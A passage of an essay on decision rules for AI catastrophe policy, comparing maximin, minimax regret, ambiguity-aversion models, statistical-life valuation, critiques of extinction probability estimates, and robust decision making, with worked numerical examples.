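The two rules differ more sharply over precautions that might not work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it would harm animals that drink there, and the lake might die anyway. At worst, adding it leads to a dead lake and sick animals, while doing nothing leads only to a dead lake, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Hansson considers this the truly precautionary choice. With his numbers, the largest regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret recommends adding it. In 1993, Chisholm and Clarke preferred minimax regret, partly because it can recommend a precaution even when nobody is sure it will work.

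The company's six months of tests have the same structure as the lake.

| Option | Model is safe | Model has a fault the tests would catch | Model has a fault the tests would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | No loss | Lose $3,400 trillion | Lose $3,400 trillion |
| Test first | Lose $5 billion | Lose $5 billion | Lose $3,400 trillion and $5 billion |

The worst outcome of testing is that the company pays for the tests and the catastrophe happens anyway. That is slightly worse than a catastrophe without the expense, so directors who follow strict maximin would release the model now. Under minimax regret they would test, because the most they could regret is $5 billion if they test and almost $3,400 trillion if they release. Most AI safety measures are costly and leave some possibility of the same catastrophe, so they fail maximin, even though people associate the rule with extreme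 caution. A costly measure can pass only if it rules out the catastrophe altogether, as people might hope a ban on building dangerous systems would.

### What a ban would give up

A ban is hard to reconcile with Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little for further gains. Sunstein warns that removing the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The people in Jones's model who would accept a substantial chance of extinction for faster growth care a great deal about those gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred suggests that defenders of maximin can reply that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Even very large gains would then count for little beside extinction. Anyone who held this view consistently would have to refuse any benefit that even slightly raised the chance of extinction.

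Sunstein ends with a more limited rule. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither has a far better best case, and following maximin doesn't mean extremely large losses. He thinks strong precautions against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and adds that they would help us sleep at night. By these standards the tests look reasonable, because the company can still sell the model six months later. A permanent ban doesn't look reasonable unless its supporters can show that the world would lose little by it.

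*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an earlier principle of Sunstein's to argue that the worst case justifies regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of the threat. Regulating could mean six months of tests or a ban, and a government can't choose between them based on the severity of the worst case alone.

### When precaution has its own worst case

If a country stops developing AI, a less careful rival could build it instead. A pause also leaves some of the danger in place. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of building a stronger model, which a pause stops, from the danger of running existing models, which grows with every month of use.

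Gan asks whether a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be could cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and also keep the delay short enough to stay ahead of a rival. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Researchers would need at least 17.2 months to reduce the danger to the cap, even with all of the company's computing power. Development takes 18 months at full speed and can be delayed by up to 12 months without losing the lead, so they have 30 months in total. The regulator can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57%, as productive as the scenario assumes.

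These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. But they show that guarding against the worst case also requires a number. A regulator who can't put a lower limit on the productivity of research can't promise to avoid both the catastrophe and the rival, and has to decide which is worse.

Society must also pay for protection against other catastrophes from the same budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and an equal number of lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend its whole budget on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely. Maximin also gives poor guidance on which danger to address first, because if several could each cause extinction, removing one leaves the worst outcome just as bad.

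The problem remains even when people know exactly what will happen. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, describe two future disasters, each of which will certainly halve consumption. Society can avert either by giving up 35% of its consumption now and later. With the other disaster still to come, averting one is worth 40%, so each looks like a bargain. They measure welfare as

−(1/C₀ + 1/C₁),

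where C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption later, both starting from 1. If society averts neither disaster, C₁ falls to 0.25 and welfare is −5. If it averts one, welfare is −4.62, and if it averts both, −4.73. It should avert exactly one, because people who have already given up 35% find a further sacrifice much more painful. This matters for a ban on AI or a programme that costs several per cent of GDP. A $5 billion delay is too small to change the value of other precautions.

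### Waiting when harm is irreversible

Delay can be worth paying for even if it protects nobody directly, because people may learn something before they do what they can't undo. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can switch each sector of its economy from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that already uses it may then be unable to switch back. Leaving out differences in how well the technology suits each sector, society should adopt it in a sector only if

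N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain, the new technology's output N minus the old technology's output O. On the right side, μ is the belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is its yearly rate if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracketed terms give the value of what a stuck sector loses, which is all future output from the old technology plus the amount by which the yearly damage, δN, exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate is ρ, and the growth rates of O and N are g_O and g_N.

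Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and the new one 150, damage would be twice the new output, λ is 10%, and η is 50%. If the discount rate is 5% and output grows at 2% with the old technology and 4% with the new, society should wait unless it thinks the chance of disaster is below about 5.5%. If the new technology grew at only 3%, the threshold would be about 9.2%. Faster growth calls for more caution here because the damage grows along with the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the odds that one is coming by about a tenth, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm.

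The planner in this model isn't averse to risk and isn't guarding against the worst case. She starts with a known probability of disaster, so the result supports waiting under the best-guess view too. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not it uses the technology. If people discover an AI system's faults mainly by using it, they learn less during a delay, and delaying is worth less.

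Officials can use the same reasoning to put off regulation. US guidance in force until 2023 told agencies they might defer a decision when they lacked data, though Sunstein points out that it also warned that delay has costs. Whether the argument for waiting supports the tests therefore depends on which mistake the company could correct later. The company can end a delay whenever it likes, but it may not be able to recall a model that others have copied or regain a lead it has lost to a rival.

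## The view that ignorance itself deserves a premium

Under maximin, the company's directors would release the model untested, because the rule considers only outcomes, not their probabilities. If the directors believe the tests would halve the danger, whatever its size, maximin ignores that useful information. Economists have built formulas for people who can't settle on one probability but can list several. Under these formulas, people who dislike ambiguity often pay more for protection than their average probability estimate would justify.

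Suppose two research teams have studied the company's system. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 10%, and the directors find the teams equally credible. On the best-guess view, they would use the average, 5.05%. If survival is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, the expected value of releasing the system is 0.999 if the lower estimate is right and 0.9 if the higher one is.

### Three formulas

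In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility. You list every probability you consider possible, work out the expected value of an option under each, and judge the option by the lowest result:

V = min (1 − p), for all p in the set P.

The only thing to specify is the set P, so the result depends on which estimates you include. With the two teams' estimates, V is 0.9, and the directors act as if the risk were 10%. The tests would cut that to 5%, so the directors would pay for them. Maxmin expected utility, unlike maximin, can therefore justify a precaution that might fail.

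An older rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives some weight to the best case as well:

V = h × (lowest expected value) + (1 − h) × (highest expected value).

The number *h* measures pessimism. At 1 the rule becomes maxmin, and at 0 the chooser looks only at the best case. Directors with an *h* of 0.73 would treat the risk as about 7.3%.

Both rules ignore every estimate between the extremes. If ten more teams each put the risk at 1%, the average of the twelve estimates would be 1.7%, but the directors' answer under either rule would stay the same. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2018), in *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, use a compromise that brings the average back in. In terms of risk, it is

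(1 − a) × average + ½(a − b) × lowest + ½(a + b) × highest.

Here *a* is the weight that the chooser moves from the average to the extremes, and *b* is the share of that weight she puts on the worse extreme. When *a* is 0 she follows the best guess, when *a* is 1 she follows Hurwicz's rule, and when both are 1 she follows maxmin. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3, the twelve estimates combine to give a risk of 4.8%.

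Economists most often use the "smooth" model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. It uses all the estimates and lets the chooser find some more credible than others:

V = φ⁻¹[q₁φ(U₁) + q₂φ(U₂)].

U₁ and U₂ are the expected values under the two estimates, and q₁ and q₂ are the chooser's degrees of belief in them, here one half each. The function φ expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If its graph is a straight line, she doesn't mind ambiguity and the formula gives the best-guess answer. If the graph flattens out as U rises, a loss under the severe estimate hurts her more than an equal gain under the mild one pleases her. A common choice is

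φ(U) = −e^(−αU)/α,

where α is the strength of her ambiguity aversion. When α is 10, each extra percentage point of risk in an estimate raises its weight in her decision by about a tenth. As *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility* points out, maxmin is what remains when α becomes infinite.

### How large the premium is

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, show that someone who follows the smooth model behaves like a best-guess chooser with a more pessimistic probability. Each estimate *p* is weighted by φ′(U), the slope of φ at the expected value that goes with it:

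p̂ = E[p × φ′(U)] ÷ E[φ′(U)].

For the two teams' estimates and an α of 10, this is

p̂ = (0.1% × e^(−9.99) + 10% × e^(−9)) ÷ (e^(−9.99) + e^(−9)) ≈ 7.3%.

The severe estimate now has 73% of the weight instead of half. The directors would pay as if the risk were 7.3%, which is 45% more than the best guess supports.

That figure holds for a measure that removes a small share of the risk. A measure that removes more also brings the two estimates closer together, so the premium on each further cut is smaller. The table shows the risk the directors would act on.

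| Aversion α | Measure removes a small share of the risk | Removes half | Removes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best guess) | 5.05% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Infinite (maxmin) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

However averse to ambiguity the directors are, they can't act on a risk above 10%, because no estimate on their list is higher. The premium can therefore at most double the value of a measure, while the two teams' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Learning which team was right would change the directors' budget far more than any change in their attitude to ambiguity.

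The premium also doesn't change the decision about the six months of tests. They break even at a probability of 1 in 340,000, far below even the mild estimate, so the directors should pay for them even without it. With an α of 10, the premium changes the decision only for a much more expensive measure, one that removes half the risk and breaks even at a risk between 5.05% and 6.8%.

However, the limit of double depends on which estimates are on the list. Suppose the directors add a third estimate, of 70%, and give it only a 1% chance of being right, splitting the rest equally between the original two. The average rises only from 5.05% to 5.7%. But with an α of 10, the risk they act on when considering a small cut rises from 7.3% to 61%. With an α of 1, it would be only 6.5%. Under maxmin it would be 70%, even if they gave the new estimate a one in a million chance.

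I think this is the most serious practical weakness of the premium view. Some AI researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 70% or more, and someone has to decide whether to include those estimates. A strongly averse government would base much of its spending on the highest estimate it couldn't rule out. To avoid this, it would need a well-supported value of α. But α describes a taste, and people's tastes about bets on coloured balls may not tell us much about their tastes concerning extinction.

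### Where the ambiguity lies

The measures considered so far remove the same share of the risk whichever estimate is right, so they do the most good in the severe case. Other measures may remove a larger share under one estimate than under another. The next table gives the value that directors with an α of 10 would put on three small measures, each of which cuts the risk by 0.05 percentage points on average.

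| Measure | Cut if the mild estimate is right | Cut if the severe estimate is right | Worth as much as a sure cut of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only in the severe case | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.073 points |
| Helps equally in both | 0.05 points | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| Helps only in the mild case | 0.1 points | 0 | 0.027 points |

All three are equally good on the best-guess view, but directors who dislike ambiguity would value the first nearly three times as highly as the last. This fits a general result of Alary and colleagues that ambiguity aversion leads people to make more effort when effort does more good under the worse estimates, and less when it does more good under the better ones. They also prove that ambiguity aversion always raises willingness to pay for removing a risk entirely, because the ambiguity disappears with the risk.

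Ambiguity about whether a safety measure works lowers its value to the directors. Suppose everyone agrees that the baseline risk is 10%, but a proposed technique will either remove all of it or do nothing, and both are equally credible. On average it cuts the risk by 5 points. But it also replaces a known 10% risk with an ambiguous risk of either 0 or 10%, which, at an α of 10, is as bad for the directors as a known 6.2%. The technique is therefore worth only as much to them as a certain cut of 3.8 points, about a quarter less than the average cut. Under maxmin it is worth nothing, because only the worst estimate counts, and in that estimate the technique fails.

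Doctors face the same contrast. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, find that a doctor who dislikes ambiguity is more inclined to treat a patient when the diagnosis is ambiguous, and less inclined when the treatment's effects are ambiguous. Treatment reduces the ambiguity that a patient who may be ill would face if left untreated, but a new drug with unknown effects adds ambiguity.

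In AI safety both the danger and the remedy are uncertain. Suppose the baseline risk is again either 0.1% or 10%, and the technique will either remove all of the risk or do nothing, independently of which estimate is right. If the directors knew that the technique would remove exactly half of the risk, they would value it 35% above the best guess. Because they don't know whether it will work, their premium falls to 4%.

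The premium could easily become a discount. For pessimists who think that no research can make a powerful system safe, today's safety research resembles the measure in the table that helps only in the mild case, so ambiguity aversion is a further reason to spend less on it. Ambiguity aversion may still be a reason to support a ban, which doesn't depend on the research. People who call for caution because "we just don't know" therefore have to specify what is unknown.

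### The value of a statistical life under ambiguity

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people will trade money for a small cut in their chance of death. In *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, Treich (2010) finds that aversion to ambiguity raises VSL when that chance is ambiguous, provided an extra dollar is worth more to people alive than dead. Someone who dislikes ambiguity acts as if the danger were higher, and people in more danger will pay more for the same cut in risk because they are less likely to be alive to use the money, which economists call the "dead anyway" effect.

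The effect is small. If a person cares nothing for what happens to her money after her death, the formula that Bleichrodt and colleagues give for VSL reduces to

VSL = (u/u′) ÷ (1 − p̂),

where *u* is the value of being alive with her present wealth, u′ is the value of one more dollar, and p̂ is the pessimistic probability from before. Take someone whose VSL would be $10 million if she knew that her risk was 5.05%. If the risk is instead either 0.1% or 10%, and her α is 10, p̂ is 7.3% and her VSL rises to about $10.25 million. Even infinite aversion raises it only to $10.55 million. Treich's numerical example also suggests that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to contain.

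This 2.5% is consistent with the 45% premium for a small proportional cut because VSL concerns an equal cut under every estimate, such as 0.05 points whether the danger is mild or severe. Such a cut saves the same number of lives in both cases, so it gets no premium for helping most when the danger is severe. The 2.5% arises only because the money is a little easier to give up. Multiplying the usual VSL by an "ambiguity factor" would therefore leave out most of the premium for a measure that works best in the severe case and wrongly add one for a measure that doesn't.

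Ambiguity aversion can even lower WTP when the people affected survive. Alary and colleagues consider a financial loss, such as a house fire, and a measure that cuts its probability by the same amount under every estimate. Money matters more to the owner after a fire, so the more likely she thinks a fire is, the more she dislikes spending on prevention now. On standard assumptions about attitudes to risk, ambiguity aversion therefore lowers her WTP for the measure. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would resemble Treich's case, while one that left most people alive but much poorer would be more like the fire.

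Treich compares an ambiguous danger with a known one, but governments more often compare two ambiguous dangers, or one danger before and after further research. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that in these comparisons, more ambiguity can lower the VSL of someone who dislikes it. Their example, applied to an average risk of 50%, starts with two equally likely possibilities, 30% and 70%. It then replaces the 30% with a 1 in 8 chance of no risk and a 3 in 8 chance of a 40% risk. This spreads out the estimates while keeping the average at 50%, yet the VSL of a sufficiently averse person falls. With an α of 10, survival worth 1 and death worth 0, that person treats the first situation as a risk of 69.3% and the second as 68.9%.

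She does so because the new spread is all on the safer side. The worst estimate is no worse and no more likely than before, and the 40% estimate is close enough to it that she still gives it some weight, whereas she had given the 30% almost none. Economists call this ambiguity prudence, a preference for being unsure when the danger is low rather than when it is high. It changes the value very little in this example, but it shows that an increase in disagreement among experts isn't by itself a reason to spend more on safety.

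All these results assume that people dislike ambiguity. Some people prefer it, particularly when losses are unlikely, and their VSL is lower when the risk of death is ambiguous than when it is known.

### A reasonable preference or a mistake

A government that adopts these formulas has to decide whether ambiguity aversion is a reasonable preference or an error. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain that if it is a reasonable preference, agencies should adjust the value of life when a danger is ambiguous. If it is an error, it distorts people's answers about what they would pay, and agencies should correct for it. The researchers give the approval of new medicines as a case where people may react too strongly to ambiguity.

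Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, reports that philosophers and economists disagree about whether a rational person may be averse to ambiguity. He discusses a moral theory by the philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve, who assume that rationality permits this aversion but doesn't require it. Suppose that Ann will go blind without treatment. One treatment has a known 50% chance of curing her, and another has a completely unknown chance. Rowe and Voorhoeve consider the unknown chance a burden on Ann, which makes her prospects worse even though the possible results are the same. On their view, a doctor who cares about her should choose the treatment with the known chance.

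The main argument against such a premium is that ambiguity aversion leads people to break their own plans and refuse free information. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You back either red or black, then draw one ball, and you win if it is yellow or the colour you backed. If you back black, your chance of winning is exactly two thirds. If you back red, it could be anything from one third to 1, so under maxmin you back black.

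Now suppose that before you commit, a friend looks at the ball and tells you it isn't yellow. The chance that it is red is now between one third and 1, and the chance that it is black is between 0 and two thirds. If you revise each probability in the usual way and apply maxmin, you switch to red. But you could have foreseen that switching to red whenever the ball isn't yellow gives you the same chance of winning as backing red from the start, which you had rejected. By your original standards, you would be better off paying your friend not to tell you.

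A best-guess chooser never has this problem, because free information can't lower the expected value of her best option. The problem is awkward for anyone who wants to use ambiguity aversion to support safety testing, since the point of a test is to learn something before deciding. A defender of ambiguity aversion can answer that you should make a plan and keep to it, backing black even after your friend has spoken. That restores consistency, but it requires you to act on a preference you no longer hold, and directors who receive alarming test results may not feel bound by what they preferred before the test. Another answer is to revise the set of probabilities in a less usual way that preserves the plan, but then your beliefs after a test depend on what you had intended to do.

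Jabarian's objection uses two urns. One holds 50 black balls and 50 white, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. You pick one, draw twice from it, putting the first ball back, and win if the colours match. The known urn gives you a 50% chance. With the unknown urn, the chance is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of black balls. This is 50% if the mixture is even and higher otherwise, such as 68% if it is 80 to 20. A doctor who always preferred known probabilities would pick the known urn and be worse off.

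This refutes a rule of thumb but not the formulas, because under all of them an option that is at least as good for every mixture can't be the worse choice. The objection is stronger if you see the first ball before choosing the second urn. If that ball is black, a maxmin chooser worries that almost all the others are white, so she switches to the known urn and gives up her advantage.

Ellsberg had found that many people kept their preference for known odds after explanation, and Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) tested this under controlled conditions in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. Participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls and 51 red, or on green or yellow from an urn that held only those colours in unknown proportions. As in Ellsberg's problem, no single probability of drawing green is consistent with preferring the known urn. Some participants could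 also let a coin toss decide between green and yellow, as Raiffa suggested, which gives a 50% chance of winning, compared with 49% for white.

Some groups first watched two short videos, neither of which recommended a choice. One explained that the coin wins half the time whichever colour comes out of the unknown urn. The other explained that once the coin has landed, you are left with a bet whose chances you don't know. Among people without the coin option, 45% of those who saw no video bet on white, compared with 58% of those who saw both, though the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Among people with the coin option, 37% of those who saw no video bet on white, compared with 23% of those who saw both. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that explanation moves people towards the predictions of the ambiguity models, which allow the bet on white only when the coin isn't available.

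The condition without a coin is the better comparison for protection against catastrophe, because Raiffa's coin doesn't help there. But the 58% figure overstates the support for ambiguity aversion. The two percentages come from different people, so they don't show that anyone kept a preference after reflecting on it. The 23% who still bet on white when the coin was available made a choice that no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows, and Kuzmics and colleagues estimate that at most 35% of participants are consistently averse to ambiguity. Across the groups without the coin option, 17% said afterwards that their preferences had become less clear.

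The order of the two videos made no difference, but showing only one of them did. Of the people without the coin option who saw only the video based on Raiffa's argument, just 27% bet on white. An agency that wanted to base a safety budget on the public's considered attitude to ambiguity would first have to decide which arguments the public should hear.

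## The view that unreliable probabilities should not set policy

The formulas for the ambiguity premium all start from a list of estimates, and one extreme estimate can dominate the result. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use such a list at all, because nobody has justified any estimate of extinction from AI well enough for a state to act on it. They don't object to companies using forecasts in private decisions, so the directors with the finished model may still multiply by a best guess. The argument applies only when a government wants to order the six months of tests.

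### Why the estimates lack support

Most forecasters justify a probability by counting similar past events, which they call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can make useful forecasts of even unusual political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with other withdrawals from international agreements. For AI catastrophe, the reference classes people have suggested include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

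Even thousands of cases may not help estimate the probability of a catastrophe far larger than any of them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends the trend in death tolls from over 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills all of humanity. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction within 50 years. If the trend curved down very slightly beyond the known attacks, the chance could be 1,000 times lower.

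A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory, as a poker player calculates the chance of a flush from the cards in the deck. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption tenuous, and it is irrelevant to whether people could control the system.

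Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal cites a survey in which college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The respondents weren't experts, so the result doesn't show that experts are equally easy to sway.

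### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Someone who can't explain her estimates might still deserve trust if her past predictions were good. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record wouldn't justify trusting her estimates of rare disasters.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000.

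The logarithmic score gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she had assigned to what then happened. F does better on average, but only just. Call G's lowest forecast ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters' methods differ only on a share ε of events, and F's average advantage on those events is itself roughly proportional to ε. Over all events her advantage is therefore of the order of ε², or 1 in 10,000. Meanwhile scores vary a great deal from one event to the next, with a variance of about 0.1. After N forecasts, chance differences between their average scores are about as large as

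√(0.1/N).

This must be well below ε² for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, so N is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, N is about a trillion.

These figures are so large because F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same events, their scores would differ only on those with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. If they predicted only such rare events, about 1,000 would be enough. A habit of exaggerating small dangers can therefore be detected in principle, but nobody has 1,000 settled questions about dangers that resemble losing control of AI, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

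Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the AI safety community a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Scoring may also push estimates up, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster with only a range in mind can expect the best score by reporting its mean. If she thinks the danger is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1%, she should report about 0.5%, which is also the figure to use on the best-guess view.

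### Reasons that the public can examine

Weak evidence alone wouldn't rule out acting on a guess, because people act on guesses all the time. Narayanan and Kapoor add the premise that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids a company to publish its model for anyone to download, the company and the people who would have used the model are entitled to an explanation, and a survey's median estimate doesn't give them one. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside arguments that the estimates are too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

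In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson replies that following this principle would invalidate much of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the dangers. He accepts that AI is more uncertain, but thinks a warning from most of a field's experts is reason enough to act. He recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, though strict maximin would reject any costly precaution that might fail.

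His examples show that governments act without exact probabilities, but not that any guess is good enough to act on, because climate scientists had measurements and a physical theory that outsiders could check. Most AI experts may also be less worried than he claims. He writes that a majority put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, but the median answer to the most general question in the 2023 survey was 5%.

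Tokson also argues that the probability estimates have some basis. An AI catastrophe requires several steps, and each has precedents. Computers already surpass people at chess and other narrow tasks, AI systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. He suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results.

Suppose one person assigns a 90% chance to superhuman AI arriving, 80% to it having harmful goals, and 70% to extinction if it does. Multiplying these gives about 50%. Another person assigns 20%, 5% and 2%, which gives 0.02%. Neither set of answers is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of about 2,500. Multiplying can also mislead when the steps are related. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming a 50% chance of surviving each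 stage of the contest. titotal thinks Silver's main mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

So Tokson's method doesn't produce a reliable probability, but it partly meets the democratic premise. Citizens can examine a claim that AI systems tend to pursue unintended goals, and ask for evidence, in a way they can't examine a bare estimate of 5%.

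### What the numbers are good for

Supporters of forecasting have a more modest defence that doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate. Numbers are less vague than words such as "negligible", and they let people track changes in opinion. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion, while news sites were still running articles that ruled it out.

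Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose inconsistencies. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that AI agents will cause a long national blackout next year, and says she would put the chance of catastrophe at 2% if they did. Her estimate today must then be at least 5% × 2%, or 1 in 1,000. She can't consistently put the chance at one in a million today and expect to raise it to 2% after such a blackout.

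Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. They support forecasts of AI's economic effects, for example, where forecasters can build up a record. But they doubt that officials interpret small probabilities well. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. The answer to the Ukraine question would also be known within about a year. A consistent set of beliefs may still get the probability of extinction wrong by a factor of 1,000, and a government that imposes a ban has to defend that probability as well as its consistency.

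### Measures that help whatever the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that don't depend on a single estimate, but work across a range of them and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They develop this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades. Their central idea is resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

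Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. The first protects institutions such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and skill through research funding, openness from AI companies and technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, whistleblower protection and duties to report accidents. They call these three groups "no regret" policies because these help however AI develops. The fourth, which includes releasing models openly so that defenders can use them, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously. That recommendation requires a judgement about how likely such a system is, which their approach was supposed to avoid.

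*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier technologies, objecting that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike those technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reject every reference class for extinction but rely on one when they predict slow change. They can answer that there have been several general-purpose technologies but no extinctions caused by machines. Still, the class of general-purpose technologies is small, and a policy based on it may fail if AI doesn't belong in it.

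Robust decision making, which analysts at the RAND Corporation developed for problems such as water supply in a changing climate, is a procedure for finding such policies. The analyst lists the possible policies and the assumptions on which people disagree. She then uses a computer model to work out how each policy would perform under thousands of combinations of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to the combinations. She looks for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, changes the policy to deal with them, and tests it again.

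Two invented policies illustrate the method. The first is a resilience programme that costs $50 billion, saves $60 billion by preventing ordinary cyberattacks, and removes 5% of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The second is a pause in AI development that costs $2 trillion and removes half the risk if rival countries join, but none if they don't. If a catastrophe would cost $3,400 trillion, as in the earlier calculation for American lives, the policies compare with doing nothing as follows.

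| Baseline risk | Resilience programme | Pause, rivals join | Pause, rivals don't join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gain $10 billion | Lose $2,000 billion | Lose $2,000 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | Gain $12 billion | Lose $1,983 billion | Lose $2,000 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | Gain $180 billion | Lose $300 billion | Lose $2,000 billion |
| 1 in 100 | Gain $1,710 billion | Gain $15,000 billion | Lose $2,000 billion |

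Resilience never loses money, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But if the risk is 1 in 100 and rivals would join, a government that chose resilience alone gives up more than $13 trillion. An analyst who minimised the largest regret would choose the pause, because its largest regret is about $3.7 trillion. If she left the bottom row out of the table, she would choose resilience. Her choice of which scenarios to include therefore partly determines which policy she chooses, as probabilities do on the best-guess view. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay made a similar point, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

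The procedure's last step offers a partial answer. A government could start the resilience programme now and prepare a pause that begins only if rivals agree and certain warning signs appear. *Radical Optionality* starts from equally deep uncertainty and argues for building governments' capacity in advance, because building it takes years and dangerous systems may arrive before it is ready. This preparation costs far less than a pause, but someone still has to decide which warning signs count.

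### The valuation behind a refusal

A government that rejects the pause for lack of justification needn't believe that the risk is low, just as a court that acquits a defendant for lack of evidence hasn't found him innocent. A state can follow a rule against coercing people on weak grounds without estimating the danger in each case. This answers the charge that every refusal conceals a probability estimate. But if the danger is real, some people will die because the state waited for better reasons, and anyone who defends the rule has to think that protecting liberty is worth those deaths.

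The defence is much weaker when a measure restricts nobody. Suppose the resilience programme saved only $40 billion in ordinary cyberattacks, so that it cost $10 billion on balance. It would then fail the requirement to be helpful even if the risk is negligible. Yet because it removes 5% of the risk, it is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe exceeds

$10 billion ÷ (0.05 × $3,400 trillion) = 1 in 17,000.

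Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between requiring licences for AI models and funding defences against AI risks. Only licensing restricts freedom in the way their democratic premise forbids. The premise therefore gives a government a reason to refuse a ban without estimating the danger, but no comparable reason to refuse the $10 billion programme, and a government that turned the programme down would be valuing protection against AI catastrophe at zero.

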